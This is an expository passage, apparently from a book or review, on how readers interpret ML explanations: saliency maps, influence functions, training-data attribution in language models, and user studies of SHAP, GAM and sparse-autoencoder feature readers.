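Suppose two networks both recognize a husky by its head. In one, the fur pattern adds 3 to the head's score and the outline of the ears adds 1. In the other, these numbers are reversed. Both maps show 4 at the head, but the first network would struggle with a shaved husky and the second with one whose ears are folded back.

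*See What I Mean?* (2025) describes how a reader fills in the missing pattern, with the example of a heatmap for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The reader looks at the red region in the centre, then interprets it using what they know about the model, the data and the method. If an angler is holding the fish, that region could contain scales, the outline of a fin and human fingers, but a reader who knows the label is "tench" will probably think of the fish.

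*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. A reader who saw only the first might conclude that the network recognised the dog's features, but the second would equally support the conclusion that it recognised a flute's.

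Rudin attributes such similarities to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever class the map is for. The way software displays maps can add to the problem. Wall and colleagues give the usual rescaling:

displayed value = (L − min L) / (max L − min L)

If three regions have values of 0, 2 and 4 for the husky and 0, 0.02 and 0.04 for the flute, both maps display 0, 0.5 and 1, so the colours do not show that the evidence for the husky is a hundred times stronger.

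One photograph can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a plausible map for the correct class is weak evidence that the network recognised anything. Rudin criticises researchers for publishing maps only for the correct class. Anyone judging a map can ask for a wrong class's map too, on the same colour scale. Rudin allows that a map can help show which parts of an image a classifier leaves out, but even a blank region needs checking because scores can cancel, as described earlier.

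The location is also less certain with vision transformers, a newer type of image model. These models divide an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them, so a patch highlighted in a late layer may carry information from elsewhere in the picture. They also have no direct equivalent of the grids that Grad-CAM needs, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM-style maps for one standard model. For one photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the expected map.

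Their audit covered 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on such models. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had made it. The audit drew on a limited set of venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Readers of these papers often can't tell which calculation produced the heatmap. When they can't, the list of rival readings has to include the authors' choice of layer and weighting.

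### Which question a map answers

A saliency map also depends on the comparison used to make it. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts maps by whether they explain a class alone or against an alternative, and by whether the class is narrow, such as "husky", or broad, such as "dog". Each combination requires a different quantity. Here, f is the model's score for a class.

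| Question | Quantity the map explains |
|---|---|
| Why husky? | f(husky) |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | f(husky) − f(shih-tzu) |
| Why dog? | Sum of f over the dog breeds |
| Why sports car and not another car? | f(sports car) − sum of f over the other cars |
| Why car and not truck? | Sum of f over cars − sum of f over trucks |

Most saliency methods produce the first kind of map, but people often want an answer to the second question. If the head adds 4 to both the husky score and the shih-tzu score, it is bright on the first map and blank on the second. Someone who used the first map to answer the second question would wrongly conclude that the model uses the head to distinguish the breeds.

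If Grad-CAM is used without its ReLU step, the map for the difference between two class scores equals the difference between the two classes' maps. The husky and flute maps might be identical before rescaling. If so, the map for "husky and not flute" is blank, and the original maps contain no information about why the model preferred one label to the other.

The formula for comparing a class with its group subtracts the scores of all the other classes in the group, so a feature they all share can appear as strong evidence against the class. Elisha and colleagues list ten classes under "car". If a wheel adds 1 to the score of each, it contributes 1 − 9 = −8 to the map for "sports car and not another car". Subtracting the average of the other nine scores would give 0, which is closer to what a reader would expect.

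The taxonomy is most useful as a checklist. Elisha and colleagues tested methods by blacking out the pixels each map ranked highest and recording how the model's probabilities changed. This measures how well a map matches the model's behavior, but not whether readers draw better conclusions when they know which question the map answers.

A reader can combine the taxonomy with Jacovi and colleagues' template to list the readings of an image map. For a husky photograph with a bright region over the head, the list might begin like this.

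| What the network encoded | Contrast case | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The markings on the fur | A shih-tzu | Painting the fur a plain colour narrows the gap between the husky and shih-tzu scores |
| The outline of the ears | A shih-tzu | Folding the ears narrows that gap, and painting the fur does not |
| A dog's face of any breed | A cat | Putting in another breed's face leaves the total score for dogs about the same |
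| Sharp edges | A blurred image | Putting in a sharp-edged object leaves the husky score about the same |

### An experiment with captioned photographs

An early experiment tested whether people could tell from saliency maps whether a network relied more on a picture or on the caption written on it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a dataset of captioned images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different probability that a random word would replace the correct caption. They then tested each network on photographs without captions, and if its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it was using the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

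They then showed maps to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They used two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, to make maps for two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and the other with captions that were always random. In each of six tasks, every worker looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, and stated their confidence.

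The maps conveyed the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method conveyed the correct answer, the other did not, so the choice of method could reverse the conclusion.

Fifty workers did six tasks each, for a total of 300 judgments. Even if every judgment was independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit from the maps, but not with a large one.

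The ground truth is also approximate. When every caption is correct, high accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough to classify the image, but the caption might have been enough too, as with the maximum function in the previous section. The ground truth is more certain for the network trained on random captions, because those captions carried no information about the correct label. Workers who saw that network's maps for cabs still perceived no difference in importance between the picture and the caption.

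The caption and the object occupied different parts of the image, so the workers had to judge which region mattered more but did not have to identify what the network had encoded there. The experiment is evidence that these maps conveyed relative importance poorly, but it does not show how well people infer what the network encoded. It also tested only two methods on a few small classification tasks, with workers who could not query the model.

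Later research found maps more useful, but only for some tasks. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a larger study of human readers, found that maps helped in some realistic tasks, but none of the methods tested helped people understand a model's failures. Even faithful maps stopped helping when the decisive regions of different classes looked alike. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), also concludes that maps can help people recognise a model's errors if the causes are tied to a location, but are of little use alone when the location does not reveal what mattered there.

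Kim and colleagues' own remedy was to test for a named property. Their method, TCAV, takes photographs that share a concept, such as stripes, along with random photographs, and finds the direction v in the network's internal activations that separates the two sets. It then calculates how fast the class score h rises in that direction:

S = ∇h · v

The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which S is positive. In the caption experiment, these scores closely matched the approximate ground truth. But Kim and colleagues did not ask the workers to interpret the scores, so the experiment did not compare how well people read the two kinds of explanation.

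A concept score specifies the internal representation but leaves open what in the input caused it. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a network that labels a cat a carnivore, with an explanation that names the concept "whiskers". The reader naturally assumes that the cat's whiskers activated the concept, but blades of long grass in the background may have done so instead. If so, a photograph with similar grass and no whiskers would activate it too.

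## Listing what a similar or influential example leaves open

A training example has many more properties that could explain its effect than a highlighted word does, because it is a whole photograph, text or loan record. Readers have to work out which part of the example matters. They also need to know why the method picked it, since example-based methods use very different calculations to choose examples.

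### Neighbours, prototypes and influential examples

A network represents an input x internally as a list of numbers, r(x). The nearest-neighbour method ranks every training example z by how similar r(z) is to r(x), and the top-ranked example is the nearest neighbour of x.

A prototype is a record that represents a class or a whole data set. Methods for finding prototypes select a small set of records that together resemble all the others. They can do this without running the model, so the bank's typical defaulter could be the same person whichever model the bank used.

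An influential example is a training example whose removal would change the prediction or its loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is.

| Example | What the method computes | What the result supports by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Similarity of two representations | The model encodes the two inputs in similar ways |
| Prototype | How well a small set of records covers the data | The record is typical |
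| Influential example | Estimated change in the prediction or loss if the example had less weight in training | Training on this example affected the output, if the estimate is accurate |

If the bank's software returns three similar borrowers who all defaulted, their similarity doesn't support the conclusion that the model turned the applicant down because of them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that retrieves similar training data for its outputs. They label this "similarity not causation" and don't claim that the retrieved texts influenced the output.

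Similarity inside a model may also differ from similarity as people judge it. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that shared words affect representations throughout a model's layers, even in models trained to capture similarity in meaning. The nearest neighbour of "The bank raised its rates" might therefore be "The bank raised its flood barriers" rather than a sentence about more expensive loans.

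### The influence formula

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. This takes a separate training run for each example. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the effect of deleting and retraining from a single trained model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) set out the derivation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

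Training chooses the parameters θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. To see what example z contributes, subtract some of its weight, ε, and minimise again:

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

When ε = 1/N, the contribution of z disappears, which amounts to deleting it. The influence function assumes that the parameters keep moving at the rate at which they start to move when ε is tiny. The loss on a test case then changes by about

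(1/N) × ∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

- ∇L(z, θ*) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss on z fastest. Training on z held that loss down, so removing z lets the parameters move this way.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. It makes the movement large in directions where the average loss curves gently and small where it curves steeply.
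- ∇L(z_test, θ*) converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the test case's loss.
- 1/N is the weight of one example.

A positive result means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped, and a negative result means that z did harm. Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, instead calculated the effect of giving z more weight, which reverses the sign. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses.

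The formula's behavior is easy to see in a model that ignores its input and always predicts the mean of its training labels. With five labels of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 6, it predicts 1.6. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and each record's gradient is the prediction minus its label, so removing a record changes the prediction by about (1.6 − label)/5.

| Label removed | Prediction after retraining | Actual change | Influence estimate |
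|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 0s | 2.00 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| One of the 1s | 1.75 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| The 6 | 0.50 | −1.10 | −0.88 |

The estimates rank the records correctly but are a fifth too small, because the formula uses the curvature for five records when only four remain. The record labelled 6 has the most influence on every prediction, even when the test case matches a record labelled 1 in every feature. Someone who compared the test case with the record labelled 6 would probably find a similarity, but it would have nothing to do with the prediction.

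The ranking also depends on whether influence means the effect on the prediction or on the loss. Suppose the correct answer for the test case is 1. The prediction of 1.6 is 0.6 too high, for a loss of 0.18. Removing the 6 makes the prediction 0.5 too low, which barely changes the loss, to 0.125. Removing one of the 0s raises the loss to 0.5. The 6 therefore affects the prediction most, but each 0 affects the loss most. The formula gets the effect on the loss wrong. For the 6, it multiplies 0.6 by −0.88 and predicts that the loss will fall by 0.53, which is impossible because the loss is only 0.18 and cannot go below zero.

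### When zero influence does not mean irrelevance

Another small model gives each input the label of the closest training record. For one loan applicant, the two closest records are duplicates describing a borrower who defaulted, and the next closest describes a borrower who repaid.

| Records removed | Closest remaining record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either duplicate | Default |
| One duplicate | The other duplicate | Default |
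| Both duplicates | The borrower who repaid | Repay |

Each duplicate has zero influence by itself, but together they decide the prediction. The earlier maximum function showed the same pattern, since either feature was enough. An auditor who took zero influence to mean irrelevance would wrongly tell the borrower that his data played no part in the decision. The problem is probably common in language models, since many web pages repeat the same fact.

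### One tiger and two predictions

Even an exact influence score doesn't show what the model learned from the example. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of animals into carnivores and non-carnivores. It labels a cat a carnivore, and an influence method returns a training photograph of a tiger. They suggest that a reader may see the tiger as a cause of the label, because the model learned from it that animals of this kind eat meat and applied that to the cat. The reader has to guess what "of this kind" means. It could mean animals in the cat family or animals with striped fur.

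The classifier then wrongly labels a lion a non-carnivore, and the method returns the same tiger. A carnivore seems an odd reason to call another animal a non-carnivore, so the reader may now take the tiger as a contrast and look for a difference between the two animals that explains the label. The lion's lack of stripes is an obvious candidate, while membership of the cat family is not, because both are cats.

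Like highlighted words, the photograph doesn't show the model's internal representation. It also doesn't show whether the tiger is a cause or a contrast, but knowing how an influence method works partly answers that question. The method's score compares the trained model with one that gave the tiger less weight, so it concerns the effect of training on the tiger, however the reader interprets the two pictures.

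The sign of the score is especially useful for the lion. If removing the tiger would raise the lion's loss, the tiger pushed the model towards the correct answer and doesn't explain the mistake. If removing it would lower the loss, the tiger contributed to the mistake, perhaps because the model learned from it to associate carnivores with stripes.

Other photographs can distinguish between the properties that the model might have taken from the tiger photograph. The table adds a third possible property, the long grass around the tiger, and assumes that the model uses only one.

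| Property the model uses | Puma on bare rock | Zebra on bare rock | Deer in long grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat family | Carnivore | Non-carnivore | Non-carnivore |
| Striped fur | Non-carnivore | Carnivore | Non-carnivore |
| Long grass | Non-carnivore | Non-carnivore | Carnivore |

The model's mistake on the lion is already evidence against the cat-family reading, but it isn't decisive, because the mane might have kept the model from recognising the lion as a cat.

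### What influence estimates measure in deep networks

The influence formula assumes that a single best set of parameters exists and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meets these conditions, and Bae and colleagues found that the formula's estimates matched the results of retraining well for this kind of model. Neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

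To investigate why, Bae and colleagues trained several kinds of network, retrained them without each of 20 random training examples in turn, and compared the results with the estimates. For five networks that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. Twenty deletions give only a rough correlation, but these results don't support treating the estimates as predictions of what retraining would do.

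Three differences between the calculations accounted for most of the gap:

- A network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different parameters from one that continues from where it was.
- Developers add a damping term so that they can invert H, and this term keeps the parameters close to their current values.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change after further training comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.

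Errors in the arithmetic itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimates are good answers to a different question. They approximate the parameters that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here θˢ stands for the trained parameters. Dᵢ penalises any change in the prediction for training example i, and the last term penalises moving the parameters. What Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function therefore describes how the model would change if it had to do worse on z while otherwise staying as close as possible to what it is now. For the same five networks, the function's correlation with the estimates was between 0.81 and 0.99.

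They argue that this is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is much weaker support for the claim that a model trained without z would have answered differently, which is how people often read an influence score.

Later research on language models has kept this definition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the definition to explain what its influence scores approximate. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which investigates how models learn grammar, interprets influence as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates for groups of examples against the response function instead of against retraining. A paper can therefore report accurate influence estimates without retraining a model.

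### How well estimates predict actual retraining

Retraining is the most direct test, but running it thousands of times with one example missing is too expensive. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual substitute, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random subsets of the data, retrain on the rest each time, and compare the actual outputs with the predicted ones:

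score = rank correlation( predicted outputs, actual outputs )

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score. Its method works backwards through every step of a training run and calculates exactly how the final output responds to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. When Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, was fine-tuned on instructions with a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC, two established methods, did no better than chance. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose towards 20%.

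This is strong evidence that influence can predict the results of retraining, but only for a narrow question. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial parameters and the order of the data, so their predictions concern what would have happened to this particular model. Finding out what models trained without the example would usually do requires averaging over many training runs, because chance differences between runs also change the output.

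The method also needs about three to five times as much compute for each test case as training the model does, and standard training procedures often have to be changed before it works. Both language-model tests involved fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the method would trace an output to the much larger body of text used in pretraining.

Removing 1% of the data at random is also a weak test of how a method handles duplicates. Both copies of a given record would disappear in only about one run in 10,000, so a method could score almost perfectly and still miss records like the bank's two defaulters.

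### What influential texts share with the output

People often want to know whether an influential text supplied the content of a language model's answer or merely resembles its wording. To test this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed from the training data every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They trained one model on all the data and another on what remained, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences, as a group, had made a difference on these questions, so a good method for finding influential text should rank them highly.

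The table shows what share of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed group, taking the highest result from three influence methods. For grammar, the models had trained on 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| What the model had to learn | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% |
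| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, from a collection of openly licensed texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

These rankings use a contrast. A sentence ranks highly if it has more influence on "himself" than on "herself":

ΔI(z) = I(z, correct sentence) − I(z, incorrect sentence)

Outside such an experiment, people often have only the model's output and no incorrect version to compare it with. For the reflexive pronouns and the words that need a negative, influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training examples. A list of influential texts therefore depends on the contrast case, much as a saliency map does.

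Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms. For facts, the top-ranked sentences were less closely related. When the most consistent of the three methods was used on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some merely contained a phrase such as "capital of", with the wrong country or none.

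About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a step that rescales the scores and gives more weight to a single name in a very short text. So a text can rank highly partly because of the method's settings.

The experiment also produced a real case that resembles the record labelled 6. Removing sentences about Warsaw helped a model name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic, because Warsaw was no longer a strong competing answer. Those sentences had affected an answer about the Czech Republic without containing any information about that country.

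The models were small by current standards, and each came from a single training run. Only 261 Wikipedia facts counted as learned by the full model but not by the filtered one. Larger models may draw on more abstract similarities, but using them doesn't make the supporting documents easy to find. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

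In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts so they would know which documents taught the model each answer. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on documents saying that made-up functions always return particular values, then asked about the functions in a format those documents never used. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the correct document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it put fewer than 10% of them in the top 50, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents that copied the questions' format, TRAK found almost none of the correct documents.

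BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because each function had a unique name. Earlier comparisons differ on whether BM25 or influence methods are better at finding the source of a fact. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, BM25 found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than the best influence method on facts. Success at this task shows that a method can find texts containing the answer, but not that those texts caused it. Ranking by similarity of representations worked poorly in all of Yu and colleagues' tests.

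They trace many of the failures to the way methods add up scores within a document. Usually only a few words state the fact, so averaging over the whole text dilutes their scores. The standard loss makes this worse because it scales each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. At p = 0.99, only a hundredth of the gradient remains. Switching to a loss without this factor and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents that one simple method found from 1% to 100%.

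However, some of the original misses may have been correct estimates of influence. When 50 documents state the same fact, deleting one should hardly matter, as with the duplicate borrowers. The benchmark counts a low score for such a document as a failure, even though the document's individual influence may be close to zero.

Yu and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked documents from a separate set of real facts and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 30% with standard EK-FAC and by 46% with both changes. For TRAK, changing the loss made the drop larger, from 8% to 40%. These results are better evidence of influence than a list of matching documents, but they apply to the removed documents as a group.

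Free-form writing is harder to check because a generated passage can combine facts, style and structure that don't correspond to any one training example, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out. The paper tests its rankings by retraining the model from scratch without the highest-ranked texts.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the most influential training sentence mentions Paris. A list of ways to interpret this result might begin like this.

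| What the model learned | After "The capital of Belgium is" | After "The French government sits in" |
|---|---|---|
| A link between Paris and France | Paris is unlikely | Paris is likely |
| That Paris is a common answer | Paris is likely | Paris is likely |
| That a capital city follows "capital of" | Paris is about as likely as other capitals | Paris is unlikely |

These prompts can help show what the model learned, but not whether it came from the highlighted sentence. Thousands of other sentences mention Paris, and finding out whether this one mattered would require retraining the model without it, and probably without many of the others.

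## How readers diverge over the same explanation

The bank's two readers are imaginary, and a list of rival readings only records what people could conclude from an explanation. To find out whether real readers disagree, researchers have to show several people the same output and record how each interprets it. Few of the studies below do this. Most measure how often readers are wrong or how much they overtrust a model. Those results are evidence of error but not necessarily of disagreement, because readers can all make the same mistake.

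### A jump at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the researchers had planted faults in it. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Being 38 then became a sign of a high income, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

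The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two tools. Five people had SHAP charts of a model made of many decision trees. The other six had charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), a type of model meant to be readable directly. Everyone also had a printed tutorial and could run their own code.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
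| Three different names for federal employment | 1 |
| Two features containing the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data and proposed for use today | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to show how to improve the model | 8 |

These counts are generous because they include anyone who showed any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants could answer the question about using the 1994 model today without a chart, since its wording nearly gives away the problem. Where the evidence was in the charts, most participants missed the fault, yet on average they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

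Four readers were suspicious of the jump at 38, while others accepted it as a fact about incomes. One GAM user didn't know why the jump was there but wrote that the chart clearly showed it and that it "makes sense". A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found the same pattern and reported a confidence of 7 out of 7. That check couldn't expose the fault because it used the altered data, where the pattern would appear whether 38-year-olds really earned more or someone had filled in ages badly.

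### One set of charts, two verdicts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same models and tools. About half saw the original charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

Two people who saw the original SHAP charts came to opposite conclusions. One was alarmed that marital status was the top predictor of income and asked whether lenders should approve loans for married people and not single ones. The other found the top features reasonable, thought that ethnicity and gender had little effect on the model, and said that widowed people earn more because they inherit assets. Part of their disagreement is about what a model *should* use. But the chart can't support the second person's claim about bias, since a low score for gender doesn't rule out bias when other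 features may carry the same information.

Kaur and colleagues quote these two people as illustrations and don't report how many others took each side. They report that 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness to deploy as low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds thought it was ready. These figures include people with the rearranged charts. Rearranging the names made participants less confident that the model was reasonable but had no detectable effect on their deployment ratings or on how many voiced suspicions.

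Many participants did not understand the charts well enough to choose between readings of them. When asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% described it accurately for the chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% did so for each of the other two kinds of chart. About half did not understand the axes at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct labels. Someone who thinks that a score of 0.20 is a predicted risk of 20% has misread the output, which is different from reaching a rival interpretation of it.

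In the survey, people who felt they understood the charts tended to answer more of the factual questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. Confidence was a worse guide to accuracy in the captioned-image experiment, where workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. However, the survey questions involved tasks like finding the third most important feature on a chart, and it is much easier to tell whether you have read a chart correctly than whether you have understood the model.

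### Whether interpretable models remove the problem

Rudin's answer to such difficulties is to stop explaining complicated models in high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read. GAMs are a leading candidate. A GAM calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up:

g(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

For a yes-or-no prediction, g is usually the log odds. Each function fⱼ can have any shape, but it depends on a single feature, so software can draw it as a curve. The curves are the model itself, not a separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it.

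This would settle the dispute at the bank. A model of this form can't raise the risk only when both problems occur together, so the second reader's account is impossible. If the two problems contribute equally, each triples the odds of default, from 1:9 to 1:3 and then to 1:1. An applicant with only a missed payment then has a predicted risk of 0.25, so the bank, which lends only below 0.25, refuses her.

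In the survey, GAM users also answered more of the factual questions correctly than SHAP users, were more confident that they understood the charts and found the task less demanding. They were more sceptical of the model when the feature names had been rearranged. The comparison is imperfect because the tools had different chart designs and explained different models, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

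In the sessions with 11 participants, people misused both tools.

| What happened | With the GAM | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the jump at 38 | One participant saw it, couldn't explain it and said it made sense | One participant found it in the altered data too and took this as confirmation |
| Trusted the tool for a poor reason | One participant found its charts transparent, having seen nothing like them before | Two participants assumed that a popular or publicly available tool must be sound |
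| Lost patience with the tool | One participant complained that it offered charts but no interpretation | One participant couldn't judge the size of the contributions from the plot |

The GAM is interpretable, so anyone looking at its age curve can see exactly what the model does with a 38-year-old. The curve doesn't show whether the jump at 38 is there because people of that age earn more or because someone entered their ages incorrectly. Similarly, when two features contain the same information about education, a GAM may divide the credit between them, making each look less important than education really is.

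Supporters of interpretable models could reply that a visible fault is at least easier to find, and one GAM user in the survey did ask what was going on with the 37- and 38-year-olds. This reply seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer an interpretable model where it performs as well as the alternatives. But a GAM settles how the model combines features, whereas most of the planted faults concerned the data.

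### What expertise changes

Training readers is another possible remedy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, using an AI literacy test and an interview to separate the two groups. All participants were between 21 and 30, so the experts had more skill than the novices but not decades of practice. Each participant received a notebook with *Titanic* passenger records, a model that predicted who survived, and a set of SHAP charts. They thought aloud as they explored the notebook, then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

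Experts began with a hypothesis about the data and used SHAP to check it, often skimming the charts and writing their own code. Novices started from the charts and investigated whatever they noticed there. Experts preferred dense plots that let them draw their own conclusions, while novices found these cluttered and preferred simple bar charts.

Novices and experts also made different mistakes. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth about the data. Several experts noticed outputs that suggested bias from unusual records, but they blamed SHAP for the bias. Only two experts recognised that the problem lay in the data and the model, and that the charts had helped to reveal it. The radiologist who saw a hospital's name highlighted on a scan could also have blamed the explanation method for a problem in the data and the model.

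Expertise made less difference to the results. Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. Scores varied widely within each group, giving this difference a standard error of about seven percentage points. The groups may well have been equally accurate. Average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both. Novices spent more time on the tutorial, but both groups spent roughly a third of the session on the SHAP charts.

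Even experts didn't always know what the scores measured. One wasn't sure whether a value of −0.86 was a slope. A SHAP value is a contribution measured from a baseline, not a slope.

Naqvi and colleagues say that novices and experts "often reached different conclusions from the same plot", but they give no count. Two of the novices they quote also contradict each other. One recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and the other took a plot to show that women were. They may have been looking at different plots, but only the second was right about the passengers, since most of the women on the *Titanic* survived and most of the men died. This disagreement came from a mistake about the direction of the effect, and rereading the plot should be enough to resolve it.

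### Three experts and the same internal features

Only one of these studies, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports a statistic for how often readers of the same material agreed. In it, three interpretability researchers examined features inside Gemma-2-9b, a language model. Features here are components of the model's internal activity, not inputs such as age or income. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks down that activity into thousands of these components, and researchers hope that each one represents a single concept. To find out what a feature represents, they look at its activating examples, which are passages of text that switch it on.

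For each feature, the experts saw activating examples, descriptions written by three language models, and scores for how well each description distinguished passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. They then judged whether the descriptions were right and, if not, what had gone wrong. A classifier trained on each expert's labels then labelled the remaining features. The table shows how many features each expert labelled by hand, followed by the final total out of 16,384.

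| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The descriptions are right | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| The examples have no coherent pattern | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
| The descriptions miss a pattern in the wording | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
| The descriptions miss a pattern in the context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |

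The large differences in the middle of the table are weak evidence of disagreement. The experts mostly labelled different features, and the classifier extended a handful of labels to hundreds or thousands of cases. The better evidence comes from features that more than one expert labelled, for which the study reports Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

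A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of experts scored between 0.481 and 0.663. If chance alone would produce agreement on 40% of features, these scores correspond to actual agreement on about 69% to 80%. Only 33 features had final labels from more than one expert. The system was designed to direct people to ambiguous cases, so agreement on ordinary features may be higher.

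The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about when to call a description correct and when to say a feature had no coherent pattern. This disagreement is substantial because one person concludes that the feature represents something and the other that it represents nothing identifiable. Someone using such features to audit a model's safety has something to monitor only if the first conclusion is right.

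The experts also used different strategies. Experts 1 and 3 studied the examples and formed a hypothesis before looking at the descriptions, while Expert 2 read the descriptions first. For one feature, the descriptions centred on the word "missing". Expert 2 looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the descriptions, but reversed the decision after looking more closely and noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two other features. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees. However, only one expert read the descriptions first, so we can't tell whether the reversals were due to the reading order or to that particular expert.

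Comparing features could also change a conclusion. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each had an accurate description, so neither looked wrong on its own. Expert 1 compared them and noticed that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", which is an odd way to divide up a concept. Expert 3 wanted to enter new text and see whether a feature responded. The system did not allow this, so the experts could not run a test that might have settled any disagreement about what a feature represented.

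### Stories, expectations and coloured boxes

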